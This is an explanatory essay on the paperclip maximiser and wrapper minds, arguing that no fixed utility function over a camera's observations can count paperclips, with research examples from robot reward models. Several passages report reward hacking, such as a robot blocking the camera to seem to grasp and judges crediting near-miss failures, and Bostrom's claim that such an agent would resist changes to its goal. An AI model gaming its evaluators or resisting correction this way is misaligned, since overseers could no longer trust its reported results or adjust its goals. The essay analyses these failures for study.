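# The paperclip maximiser as a wrapper mind: why a fixed utility function over observations fails

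## What the paperclip maximiser and the wrapper mind are

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial agent that values only the number of paperclips in the world. It always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to think about machines that are very good at reaching a goal people would find worthless. It is also a stock example of a wrapper mind, an agent whose whole planning process serves one fixed goal that nothing inside the agent can revise.

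Both ideas depend on a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as large as it can. It is unclear whether anybody could write the paperclip maximiser's rule in a form a machine could use, even though counting paperclips sounds trivial. Most discussions take the rule as given and ask what an agent with that goal would do to everything else. A programmer who tries to write it has to decide what information the function will receive, and much of the difficulty comes from that decision.

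### Where the thought experiment comes from

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used the paperclip maximiser twice in a short paper on superintelligence, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). He defined superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at nearly everything. He first used the example to argue that artificial minds need not share human motives. A machine might have service to humanity as its highest goal and no wish to rebel, or it might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal. He later used the example to illustrate the risks. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing a goal system, and the resulting machine converts first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

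It is less clear who first thought of the paperclip maximiser. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, attributes the first mention to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It says he made it on a mailing list for a futurist group called the Extropians. A message from March 2003 is one candidate for that first mention. The revision history of Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* shows that an older version of the entry credited conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003.

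In the popular version of the story, somebody instructs an AI to run a paperclip factory and the AI obeys too well. Yudkowsky has called this a silly idea and a distortion of his example. According to LessWrong, the example used paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and people don't have strong feelings about paperclips, as they would about curing cancer. Many readers took the example literally and concluded that humans had given the machine the wrong goal, which researchers call an outer alignment failure. Yudkowsky says he meant an inner alignment failure, in which developers train a system to do something sensible but the training leaves it with a utility function nobody intended. The arrangement of matter that scores best under that function happens to be a tiny molecule shaped roughly like a paperclip, which is why the machine was later called a squiggle maximiser.

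Bostrom's second passage is closer to the factory version, in which a person writes the utility function, because the mistake it describes is one of design. In Yudkowsky's version, a training process produces the function and nobody writes it down, so an argument that nobody could write such a function by hand would not refute his story. Learning a utility function from examples raises separate problems. Writing one by hand is the simpler case, and it shows most clearly what any such function has to do.

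### Linear utility

The exact definition is in a wiki entry. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, makes the agent's utility linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If there are *n* paperclips and paperclip number *i* lasts *dᵢ* seconds, then

U = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

A thousand paperclips that last one year score the same as one paperclip that lasts a thousand years. The agent therefore has a reason to protect old paperclips from rust as well as to make new ones. If all paperclips last equally long, maximising the score is the same as maximising the number of paperclips.

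Linear utility rises by the same amount for every extra paperclip, so the agent never has enough. Linearity also makes the agent indifferent to risk. Suppose it has one million paperclips and somebody offers it a coin toss that will leave it with 2.1 million on heads and none on tails. The expected number is 1.05 million, more than it has now, so the agent accepts. If it wins and is offered the toss again on the same terms, it accepts again for the same reason. After ten tosses, it has about 1.67 billion paperclips with probability 1 in 1,024, and otherwise it has none. The expected number is about 1.63 million, and each of the ten decisions was correct by the agent's own standard.

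People do not treat money this way. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk Yudkowsky gave at Stanford in 2016, describes a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people take the certain million. An agent whose utility was linear in dollars would take the gamble, because its expected value is $4.5 million. Preferring the certain million is compatible with a utility function, as long as the function flattens out so that the fifth million adds much less utility than the first.

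The talk uses the example to make a different point, about consistency. Most people offered a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million now choose the $5 million. No utility function allows both choices. If the utility of getting nothing is zero, and u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of one and five million dollars, the first choice means that u(1) is greater than 0.9 × u(5). Halving both sides makes 0.5 × u(1) greater than 0.45 × u(5), which is the reverse of the second choice. Somebody who holds both preferences will pay a penny to switch from one option to the other before a coin falls and another penny to switch back afterwards. The standard reason for describing a capable agent by a utility function is that choices that fit no such function leave the agent open to losses it could have avoided. The argument doesn't determine which function the agent has, so the function need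 not be linear or value paperclips.

A utility function need not be linear to produce endless effort. The same talk imagines a robot whose utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. That function has a maximum, but the robot can always make it slightly more probable that the cauldron is full, so it has a reason to keep pouring. A linear function gives the same incentive and has no maximum. It is the natural choice for a thought experiment because it is the simplest rule that counts paperclips.

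Yudkowsky's definition also covers a bounded maximiser, which cannot examine every possible action. Such an agent only has to prefer the action with more expected paperclips when it has worked out the consequences of two actions. It would also seek matter, energy and scientific knowledge, because these are useful for making paperclips, though none of them appears in the formula.

### The wrapper mind

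"Wrapper mind" is a newer term for a utility maximiser that emphasises its structure. The agent has many abilities, with a goal-directed process wrapped around them.

The definition combines several assumptions. The agent has a single terminal goal, one it pursues for its own sake. The goal is a part of the agent that the agent's own workings never modify. The outermost loop of the agent's activity searches for whatever serves that goal best, or the agent behaves exactly as if it did. That loop decides which of the agent's abilities to use at each moment and how to use them. Control runs only from the loop to the abilities, so nothing the agent learns while using them can change the goal.

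A paperclip maximiser might play chess to win prize money and buy wire. While it plays, some routine inside it searches for winning moves. This routine accounts for the strength of its play, since the goal of maximising paperclips doesn't help it choose between moving a bishop and moving a knight. Its ability to prove theorems or guess what people are thinking would likewise come from such routines. The wrapper only starts and stops them and sets what they are used for.

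Having a fixed goal is different from having consistent preferences. Someone may rank all options without contradiction this year and rank them in a different order next year, also without contradiction, whereas a wrapper mind keeps the same ranking permanently. Bostrom argued that such an agent would choose to keep its goal because it judges every option by that goal, and adopting a different one would usually make the current goal less likely to be achieved. He limited the argument to machines with a definite, clearly identified top goal, and doubted that humans have one. The argument explains why a wrapper mind would remain one, but not whether capable agents become wrapper minds in the first place, which researchers dispute.

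### State, observation, history and state estimate

Understanding what a wrapper mind's utility function could take as input requires separating the world from what the agent knows about it. For example, someone sitting at a desk may wonder whether there is any milk in the fridge because they do not know what is in it.

The *state* is how the world actually is at that moment, including what the person cannot see. In this case, the carton is empty. The *observation* is what the person senses at that moment, which is a desk and a closed kitchen door. The *history* is the full record of actions and observations so far: buying a carton on Monday, pouring from it on Tuesday, hearing a flatmate make breakfast an hour ago. The *state estimate*, also called a belief state, is the probabilities the person assigns to the possible states given that history, for example 80% that there is some milk and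 20% that there is none.

Now the flatmate walks past with a black coffee. Suppose she drinks it black nine times in ten when there is no milk, and two times in ten when there is. To update the estimate, we multiply each old probability by the chance of seeing a black coffee in that case. This gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for no milk and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for some milk. We then divide 0.18 by the total of 0.34, which gives a probability of about 53% that the carton is empty. The observation has raised the estimate from 20% to about 53%, although the state of the carton has not changed.

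The person also relies on a *world model*, an internal account of how the world works, which here includes the fact that flatmates use up milk. They rely too on being able to act under *partial observability*, meaning that observations reveal only part of the state, as is the case for every agent that acts in the physical world.

### How the agent chooses

A wrapper mind repeats a short loop. An example is a small paperclip maximiser that controls one workshop. It has a camera above the output tray and a machine that bends wire. For simplicity, it looks only one day ahead.

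1. The agent observes. The camera delivers a picture of the tray, and the newest paperclips have scratches on them.
2. It updates its state estimate, using the previous estimate, its own last action and the new observation. The arithmetic is that of the milk carton. Scratches are more common when a part of the machine is worn, so the agent now gives a probability of 30% to a state in which the part will fail at midday tomorrow.
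3. It generates plans, which are sequences of possible actions. One is to run the machine all day. Another is to stop for two hours in the morning and replace the part.
4. It predicts what would follow from each plan, by running its world model forward from the state estimate. If the machine runs all day and the part holds, there will be 10,000 new paperclips, and if the part fails there will be 5,000. Replacing the part leads to 8,000 either way.
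5. It scores the predicted futures with its utility function and weights each score by its probability. Running all day comes to 0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 5,000 = 8,500. Replacing the part comes to 8,000.
6. It acts on the plan with the highest score, which is to run the machine, and returns to the first step.

The part of the agent that does the search is the *planner*. A plan's score is the probability of each future it might lead to multiplied by that future's utility, summed over all those futures. An idealised agent considers every possible plan. Choosing among just ten actions each hour gives 10²⁴ possible plans for a single day, so a real machine would have to search selectively, but the order of the steps would stay the same.

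Engineers know roughly how to build most of these steps. They already have cameras and methods for updating probabilities, learning predictive models and searching through plans. The goal enters only at step 5. If the function there counted diamonds instead, the same sensors, world model and planner would serve a diamond maximiser. Researchers call the underlying claim, that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal, the orthogonality thesis.

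Step 5 of the example also took the figures 10,000, 5,000 and 8,000 as given. Inside a machine, a predicted future is a large collection of numbers in whatever form the world model uses, and none of them need be labelled "paperclips". Some function has to turn that collection into a paperclip count. It has to do so for futures that have not happened, which nobody can inspect, and for futures unlike anything its designers ever saw, because the planner will propose those too. The loop assumes that this function exists from the moment the agent starts and gives correct, consistent answers for every future it receives. Such a function is a *utility oracle*.

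The assumption is harmless in some settings. The rules of chess define which final positions are wins, and they never change, so a programmer can write the scoring function in a few lines. No such rules exist for paperclips in the physical world. The same assumption appears as a condition in the 2016 talk, where MIRI states the orthogonality thesis for any compact utility function "that you can actually evaluate over the world" and gives "count all the paperclips" as an instance. If the condition holds for paperclips, the rest of the argument can proceed. Trying to write the function would test whether it holds.

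### Utility, reward and AIXI

Utility, reward and value are easily confused. Utility is the number an agent's own utility function assigns to an outcome. Reward is a number a learning agent receives step by step as it acts, as in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does. Value is a forecast of how much reward will follow from a given state. For example, a chess program might receive a reward of 1 at the end of a game it wins. Its estimate halfway through the game that it will win 70% of the time from that position is a value.

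Utility and reward are often mathematically interchangeable, since for a finite problem one can usually design rewards that lead to the same choices as a given utility function. For the paperclip maximiser, the difference that matters is their source. The agent calculates the utility of a future itself, but it receives reward from something else, which in most experiments is code in the environment written by a human designer.

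AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has no utility function over states of the world, though writers often present it as the standard example of an agent that maximises a fixed one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes how AIXI works. At every time step, the agent sends an action to its environment, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it assigns probabilities to all environments that a computer could simulate. It uses the whole record of actions, observations and rewards so far to pick the action with the highest expected reward, counting future rewards as well as the next one. No real computer could run AIXI because the calculation is uncomputable, but it is useful as a model of ideal learning from scratch.

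AIXI therefore doesn't need a utility oracle like the one in step 5. Rewards are part of the input it has learnt to predict, so its predictions already include them and it only has to add them up. It does resemble a wrapper mind in that nothing it learns changes its rule of maximising expected reward. But to turn AIXI into a paperclip maximiser, somebody would have to attach a device to its reward input that sent larger numbers when there were more paperclips in the world. They would then face the original problem outside the agent, because the device would have to count paperclips everywhere.

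AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* calls such agents dualistic, because they interact with their environment only through fixed input and output channels and are made of different stuff from everything else. A paperclip maximiser in a real workshop is an embedded agent. Its camera, its memory and the chip that runs its utility function are physical objects in that workshop, and the agent can alter them as it can alter anything else there.

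### What the function could read

We now need to write the scoring function for paperclips. It returns a single number, which is the count of paperclips or, in the full definition, the sum of the seconds each one exists. We still have to choose its input, and an agent with the loop above has only a few kinds of information it could use.

| Input to the function | What it contains | In the paperclip workshop |
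|---|---|---|
| Current observation | What the sensors deliver at one moment | The latest picture of the output tray |
| Whole history | Every action and observation so far | All pictures since the agent started, with every command it has sent to the machine |
| State estimate | The probabilities of the possible states, given the history | 60% that the storeroom holds 40,000 paperclips, 40% that it holds 35,000 |

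The table omits the state itself because the agent has only observations and what it can work out from them. Of the three inputs, the current observation is the last entry in the history, and the history and a world model together determine the state estimate. Because the planner evaluates possible futures, the function receives a predicted version of its input: the picture the camera would deliver tomorrow, the history the agent would have by then, or the state estimate it would hold.

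## Describing what a world full of paperclips looks like

The simplest utility function scores the current observation. In the workshop, it would assign a number to a predicted picture of the tray. Whoever writes the function must therefore know what success looks like, which is easy for one output tray. But the paperclip maximiser's goal covers all the matter it can ever reach, and nobody knows what a region of space full of paperclips looks like.

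### A target nobody has seen

The agent's utility function counts paperclips and the seconds they last, but it doesn't specify their arrangement, which determines what the world would look like. If the agent turned the whole Earth into paperclips and left them in one heap, the heap's gravity would crush most of them into plain metal. An agent that wanted a high count would probably keep them in many small clusters instead. From a distance, these might look like grey haze or scattered bright points, depending on their spacing and the direction of the light. If the agent had also taken the stars apart for material, there would be no light, and an ordinary camera would take the same black picture of the agent's best achievable outcome as of an empty universe.

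A designer could guess what a world full of paperclips looks like, but the planner searches for whatever scores highest, so a wrong guess becomes the agent's goal. If the function gives its top score to pictures of a shiny silver sphere, the agent has a reason to build the sphere, even if it contains no paperclips. The function also has to rank everything between an empty tray and the final outcome, because nearly all the plans the agent compares lead to one of these intermediate outcomes.

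### How many paperclips fit in one picture

Knowing the target's appearance would still not be enough for a linear utility function. Say a paperclip must cover at least 100 pixels before any program can recognise it. A 10-megapixel camera has 10,000,000 pixels, so one picture can show at most

10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 100,000

recognisable paperclips, and only if they fill the frame without overlapping. A function that counts the paperclips in the picture can never return more than this. A plan that leads to a million paperclips and a plan that leads to a billion get the same score, and the agent has no reason to prefer the second.

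A better camera would raise the ceiling but not remove it. The ceiling also means that the agent is no longer indifferent to risk, as it would be with linear utility. Given a choice between a certain 100,000 paperclips and a 99% chance of a billion, it takes the certain 100,000, because the score is capped at 100,000 and the gamble's expected score is therefore only 99,000.

The function could be designed to recognise a planet covered in paperclips from far away and return an enormous number without counting each clip, but that number would depend on assumptions about what the surface is made of and how deep the material goes, which the picture doesn't show. If the Earth filled the frame of this camera, each pixel would cover a square about four kilometres across, with room for more than 60 billion ordinary paperclips in a single layer. The camera would record one shade of grey for all of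 them, and it might record much the same shade for bare steel.

The camera could also point at a counter, since a few digits can show a very large number. But somebody would first have to build the counter, and AIXI's reward input has the same problem.

### Different worlds with the same picture

An ordinary camera records the colour and brightness of the light from each direction, but not distance. A good photograph of paperclips, placed in front of the lens, can therefore give the same picture as a tray of paperclips. So can a tray of wire pieces that look like paperclips from above but could not hold two sheets of paper together.

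A confusion of this kind occurred in an early experiment on learning from human judgement. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs without giving them access to a reward function. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward function to these choices, trained the agent to score well on it, and then collected more comparisons. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the error to the evaluators seeing the scene from a single perspective.

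The evaluators knew what grasping looks like, but two different states of the world, one a success and one a failure, produced pictures they could not tell apart. The team added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. This fixed one task, after the researchers had seen how it went wrong.

The same world can also produce many different pictures. An object's area in a picture shrinks with the square of its distance, so a paperclip that covers 10,000 pixels from half a metre away covers 100 from five metres and only one from fifty. If paperclips cover a large floor, the camera can show 1,000 of them from half a metre and 100,000 from five metres, which raises the score a hundredfold without any change to the floor. An agent that can move its camera could therefore raise its score by backing away. Even if the camera stays still, a different lamp or a scratch on the lens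 changes the picture, and whoever writes the function would have to make sure that none of these changes affected the count.

### How engineers specify a visual target

Robot engineers have to solve a smaller version of this problem whenever a robot must detect whether it has finished a task. Their methods differ in how much the designer must know in advance.

The most direct way is to write the test by hand. The OpenAI team wrote a function for a robot learning to backflip, to compare with its learnt reward. The function multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with the robot's height and with two smaller terms. It took two hours to write, and the robot did flip, though less elegantly than one that learnt from less than an hour of human comparisons. The function was short because the simulator supplied height and rotation as numbers, whereas a camera supplies pixels.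 To score the workshop tray, a programmer might count the silver pixels and divide by 100, but the result would include foil, a dropped screwdriver and the glare of the lamp. Every new task also needs a new function. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 more recent methods meant to avoid this work.

#### Goal images

With a goal image, the designer supplies a picture of the scene as it should be, and the robot tries to make its own camera's view match. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) shows how far this can go. The researchers first trained a network on video, so that it could turn any frame into a large grid of numbers that summarises the frame's contents. They then trained a second network on about 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how the grid changes when a robot arm makes a given movement. If *z* is the grid for the goal image and *p*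 is the predicted grid after a candidate sequence of movements, the planner looks for the sequence with the smallest

E = |p₁ − z₁| + |p₂ − z₂| + … + |pₙ − zₙ|

The arm makes the first movement of that sequence, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again. The robot's utility is in effect −E, a score for the predicted observation.

The researchers tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training recordings, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The arm reached the pictured position every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up an object and put it in the right place in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box. These pick-and-place tasks needed three pictures rather than one, showing the object in the robot's grip, then near its destination, and finally in place. The researchers fixed in advance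 how many steps the robot would spend on each picture.

These are good results for a robot in an unfamiliar room, but the robot needed help that a paperclip maximiser would not have. The network has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, which is often ambiguous because the robot's base is out of frame. The researchers therefore tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. They also list the need for a goal image as a limitation, since people may find it more natural to describe a task in words.

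Goal images suit paperclip maximising especially badly because they specify a stopping point, and no photograph can express "as many as possible". If the designer photographs a tray of 500 paperclips, a tray of 600 scores lower because it differs from the photograph, and so does a tray with the same 500 arranged differently. Liang and colleagues point out another weakness, which also affects ordinary tasks. A robot that draws back its hand to get a better grip is making progress, but its view may now differ more from the goal image, so a score based on distance from that image can fall.

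#### Success classifiers

A success classifier is a program that learns to tell successes from failures. The designer supplies labelled examples instead of a rule. According to Liang and colleagues, a classifier can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover, so one trained without examples of wrong objects may well accept them.

Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so examples of failure are scarce. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created some by pairing videos of successes with instructions the robot had not carried out, and by cutting videos short. They used these examples to train models that grade an attempt from 1 to 5. When they left these examples out of training, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

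Examples from one setting also help less in another. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) built a success detector by further training a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, on 52,598 robot episodes. The detector was scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it gets right, so guessing scores 50%. On 268 new attempts by a type of robot in the training data, the extra training raised balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2%. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots outside that data, the detector scored 78.2% and the original model 79.4%. The second set was probably harder, because general-purpose models also did worse on it, but the extra training brought no benefit there even though the tasks were still ordinary ones for robot arms.

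Chen also collected 200 videos that robot hobbyists and researchers had published. A person who tried to label them could not tell in 65 cases whether the robot had succeeded. More labels cannot help when the video doesn't show the outcome. When Chen's model received only the final frame of an attempt, the chance that it scored a random success above a random failure fell from 89% to about 78% on the unfamiliar robots. A function of the current observation would also receive only that final frame.

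#### Vision-language models as judges

Designers can also use an unmodified general vision-language model. They write a sentence such as "open the middle drawer" and have the model rate how well the robot did. This method requires designers to know the least about what objects look like, because the model's training has already covered drawers, towels and paperclips.

Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models, most of them general-purpose models from 2025, on 2,831 robot videos. GPT-5 was off by an average of 0.81 points on the five-point scale, but its error ranged from 0.28 on one group of videos to 1.37 on another. The errors also affected training. A robot arm's success rate at putting a toy monkey on a towel rose from 5% to 75% when it learnt from human verdicts, but reached only 10% when the judge was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model Google trained for robotics. With the team's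 own specialised model as the judge, it reached 50%.

Newer models judge finished attempts better. Liang and colleagues compared 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots, and looked at failed attempts that resemble successes, such as pressing a switch that does not flip or putting the right object in the wrong place. They counted a failure as falsely credited if it scored at least as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. GPT-6.1 Sol and two specialised models falsely credited few of these failures, while three other specialised models falsely credited half or more.

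Robometer, one of the two specialised models that did well on this test, did badly when a wrong object looked much like the right one. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it to judge a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. An attempt usually counts as successful when Robometer gives success a probability above 0.6. In one set of attempts, 73% of real successes passed this threshold, but so did 89% of the failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer. A random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, but it outscored a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The overall figure hid this problem because most failures were attempts that achieved very little, and those were easy to spot. Robots trained against such a score can learn the behaviour it wrongly rates as success, which is a danger with any learnt utility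 function.

A stricter threshold is one remedy. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model was too optimistic when asked for a plain yes or no, and so accepted a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives. A stricter threshold can do little for the drawer, though, because no threshold separates two groups whose scores are nearly the same.

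Models also have trouble when evidence is missing. More than a third of the single camera views in the videos that Liang and colleagues collected gave only partial or insufficient evidence of the outcome. When a view showed nothing relevant, most judges that compared two frames at a time still reported progress. General models that received the whole video more sensibly kept their scores nearly constant, but none of the 27 could report that the evidence was insufficient. Changing the main camera could also change the verdict on the same events. Extra cameras improved the results of five judges that had separate inputs for them. A judge like these would likewise give a black picture of a dark universe a score, with nothing to mark it as a guess.

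### How far the objection reaches

The objection is weak in a workshop. Paperclips are about as easy to recognise as any manufactured object, and photographs of them are common. A designer with a fixed camera and one tray can take thousands more, label them, and find and correct the function's mistakes. If the goal were to keep 500 paperclips on the tray without overlaps, a function of the current picture would probably be enough.

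A designer could also prepare for sights that nobody has seen by rendering regions of space with paperclips in thousands of arrangements, under every sort of light, and training a classifier on the images. This weakens the claim that the designer must know the target's appearance in advance, since the classifier would only need to cover the possibilities. But the designer would still have to think of those possibilities, along with near misses such as steel dust, clips flattened by pressure, and objects that look like paperclips at the camera's resolution. The drawer experiment suggests that judges fail on near misses, and here there would be no real examples to test the classifier on.

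The robot researchers could also correct their mistakes. Once they had seen what went wrong, they drew lines into the scene, moved the camera or added failures to the training set. A wrapper mind's utility function is fixed from the start, so its designer would have to get the pictures right before the agent had produced any. The objection is therefore strong against a fixed function with a vast goal, but much weaker against one that people can keep repairing.

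An agent could get around the limit of 100,000 paperclips more practically by sampling. Foresters estimate the number of trees in a forest by counting the trees in sample plots and scaling up. The agent could similarly visit 1,000 random spots, take close-up pictures at each until it had counted the clips in one cubic metre, and multiply the average by the volume of the whole region. If the average were 2,000 clips per cubic metre, a cubic kilometre would contain about 2 trillion. But to calculate this total, the agent has to remember what it saw at the other 999 spots, and a function that reads only the current observation has no access to that information.

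## Counting paperclips that are out of view

If the utility function depends only on the current observation, a paperclip adds to the score only while the camera points at it. When the agent turns away from a full bin, the score drops to zero, just as it would if the clips had been destroyed. This seems to imply that the agent would keep looking at the paperclips it already has, because turning away to make more would lower its score.

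### The price of looking away

A small example shows when this is true. A bin with 100 paperclips stands at one end of a room and a machine at the other. At each step, the agent can either look at the bin and score one point for every clip its camera sees, or work at the machine, which sends one clip down a chute into the bin but scores nothing because no clips are in view. The agent's utility is the sum of its scores over *T* steps.

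Staring at the bin for all *T* steps earns 100*T*. If the agent works for *m* steps first, the bin holds 100 + *m* clips and there are *T* − *m* steps left to look at them, so the total is

(T − m)(100 + m)

The agent should do all the work first, because a clip made early is counted in every later look. Working for *m* steps beats staring by *m*(*T* − 100 − *m*), which is positive only if *m* is less than *T* − 100. The agent can't work for less than one step, so working beats staring only if *T* is more than 101. The best amount of work is (*T* − 100)/2 steps. The totals for an agent with 1,000 steps are as follows.

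| Steps of work | Clips in the bin afterwards | Steps left for looking | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 101 | 999 | 100,899 |
| 450 | 550 | 550 | 302,500 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 0 | 0 |

The agent therefore works for 450 steps and triples its score. Only an agent with a short life stares from the start.

An agent that discounts the future may also stare from the start. Suppose it has no last step and multiplies each score by a factor *γ* (below 1) for every step of delay. Staring forever gives a total score of 100/(1 − *γ*). Working for one step and then staring forever gives 101*γ*/(1 − *γ*), which is more only if *γ* exceeds 100/101, or about 0.990. With *N* clips in the bin, another step of work is worthwhile only while *N* is less than *γ*/(1 − *γ*). An agent with a discount factor of 0.999 would therefore work until the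 bin held 999 clips and then stare at them forever. It would stop even though the machine still worked and linear utility was supposed to make it always want more clips.

The staring objection is therefore too strong as a prediction about patient agents, which do work, but only to fill their own field of view. An agent that counted every clip in existence would stay at the machine for all 1,000 steps and finish with 1,100 clips in the bin, twice the staring agent's 550. If the machine could send 1,000 clips per step to a warehouse the agent will never visit, the staring agent would still prefer to add one clip to the bin. Because the camera can recognise at most 100,000 clips, a staring agent running for a million steps would work for the first 99,900 and look at the full bin for the other 900,100.

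In psychology, *object permanence* is the understanding that things continue to exist when they go out of view. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) defines it by behaviour: an agent has it if it acts as though objects continue to exist when it cannot perceive them. The patient agent does this when it spends 450 steps with its back to the bin, because its world model predicts that the clips will be there when it turns round. *BeyondSight* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, defines object permanence by what a system represents, and requires it to keep representing any road user it has observed while the sensors temporarily miss them. The patient agent can meet that requirement too. Its world model includes the hidden clips, and only its utility function leaves them out.

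### Scoring the whole history

Defining the function over the whole history isn't enough by itself to fix this. The staring agent's total is already a function of the history, since it adds up the clips in every picture so far, and it counts the same clip again each time the agent looks at it. A better function might add up the number of clips last seen in each room. An agent could then carry the same 100 clips through 50 rooms, photograph them in each, and score 5,000. To prevent this, the function would have to stop counting clips in a room once the agent has carried them out.

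A function that avoids both mistakes returns the expected number of clips, given everything the agent has seen and done:

U(h) = Σₛ P(s | h) × N(s)

Here *h* is the history, *s* is a possible state of the world, *N*(*s*) is the number of paperclips in that state, and *P*(*s* | *h*) is the probability of that state given the history, under the agent's state estimate. The function multiplies each possible count by its probability and adds up the results. Adding these scores over all time steps gives the expected total number of seconds that paperclips last, as in Yudkowsky's definition.

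Say the agent leaves two clips in a damp room, where each clip independently has a 0.99 chance of surviving each step. After one step, both survive with probability 0.9801, exactly one survives with probability 0.0198, and neither survives with probability 0.0001. The expected count is

0.9801 × 2 + 0.0198 × 1 + 0.0001 × 0 = 1.98

With 100 clips, the same calculation gives 99 after one step and 100 × 0.99ᵏ after *k* steps, or about 90.4 after ten steps and about 50 after 69. While the agent is away, the score falls at the rate the clips are likely to be disappearing. If the agent comes back after ten steps and finds 93 clips, that picture becomes part of the history and the estimate continues from 93.

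An agent can't raise its expected score under this function just by looking. Suppose a closed box contains either 200 clips or none, with equal probability. The function counts it as 100 clips. If the agent opens the box, the count becomes 200 or 0, which still averages 100. For any plan, the function's average score over all the histories the plan could lead to equals the number of clips the agent expects the plan to produce. An agent that maximises this average therefore maximises the expected number of real paperclips, visible or not, provided that its world model gives the right probabilities.

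The agent still has a reason to look when the result could change what it does. Suppose there is a 5% chance that water has got into the bin and will ruin all 100 clips unless the agent moves them. Looking takes one step, moving the clips takes ten, and the agent could make one clip per step instead. Looking gains 0.05 × (100 − 10) − 1 = 3.5 clips on average, so the agent looks. If the chance of a leak were only 1%, looking would lose 0.1 clips on average, and the agent would keep making clips.

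Under partial observability, a utility function of the current observation therefore fails, but some functions of the observation history can still work. The history can be used to estimate the state by assigning a probability to each possible state. If the utility of each state is known, the utility of the estimate is their probability-weighted average.

### Dewey's observation-utility maximiser

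The general form of an agent that scores histories comes from Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. He argued that the goal of reinforcement learning agents like AIXI, to maximise expected reward, does not match what people want. His observation-utility maximiser has no reward input. In place of the sum of rewards, it has a utility function *U* that the agent itself applies to its complete record of actions and observations. For each action *a* that it could take next, it calculates

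V(a) = Σₕ P(h | history so far, a) × U(h)

The sum runs over every history *h* the agent might have by the end of its life, assuming it chooses its later actions in the same way. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

This definition doesn't restrict *U*. If *U* adds up the clips in each picture, the agent fills its bin and keeps looking at it. If *U* adds up the expected number of clips at each step, the agent makes more clips and also values those in the warehouse, which it can't see. If the observations include a reward signal and *U* adds up the rewards, the agent behaves like AIXI. Dewey's definition thus allows the repair, but somebody still has to supply the right *U*. Dewey went on to propose agents that learn *U*.

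Nobody could write this *U* as a list of histories with their scores. An uncompressed 10-megapixel colour picture takes up about 240 million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 240 billion possible records of 1,000 pictures. *U* has to be a rule, and to give the expected count, the rule has to turn pictures and past actions into probabilities for what is now in the bin, the damp room and the warehouse. To do this, it must contain a world model, including the facts that steel rusts and that clips do not pass through walls. *Model-based Utility Functions* makes this explicit by first inferring a model of the environment from the history and then computing utility from the model.

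### What learnt world models keep of hidden objects

In the damp room, the survival rate of 0.99 was given, but a real agent would have to learn from experience that hidden clips still exist and how they change while out of view. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues more generally that under partial observability, memory is a necessary part of estimating the state. Recent experiments show that learnt models do this only partly and make several kinds of mistake.

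Agents that learn from reward can remember hidden objects if they have a suitable memory. In an experiment in *Towards mental time travel* (2021), an agent watched objects jump out of three identical boxes and go back in. After the lids closed and the agent had to face the other way, it earned a reward for going to the box that held a named object. An agent with a hierarchical memory mastered the task even with a 30-second delay after each object appeared, but agents with an LSTM, an older type of network, could not learn even the shortest version. The agents had to remember which box held which object to earn the reward reliably. A general world model trained only to predict video gets no such reward, so it is less clear that it will keep track of things it cannot see.

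#### Objects that vanish

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested this on V-JEPA 2, the video model behind the robot arm that worked from goal images. Its encoder turns the visible video into numbers, and its predictor fills in the numbers for the parts that the encoder did not receive. The researchers drew scenes in which a ball went out of sight, and prepared two versions of what came next, one with the ball still there and one with it gone. They then checked which version the predictor's output for the hidden region resembled more.

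When a moving ball disappeared, one of the three model sizes produced output closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes immediately afterwards, but in none about a quarter of a second later. The other two sizes also stopped tracking the ball almost at once. The models did better when the ball had stopped before it disappeared, but even the best size averaged 41% of scenes. Copying the last view would have scored 97% or more.

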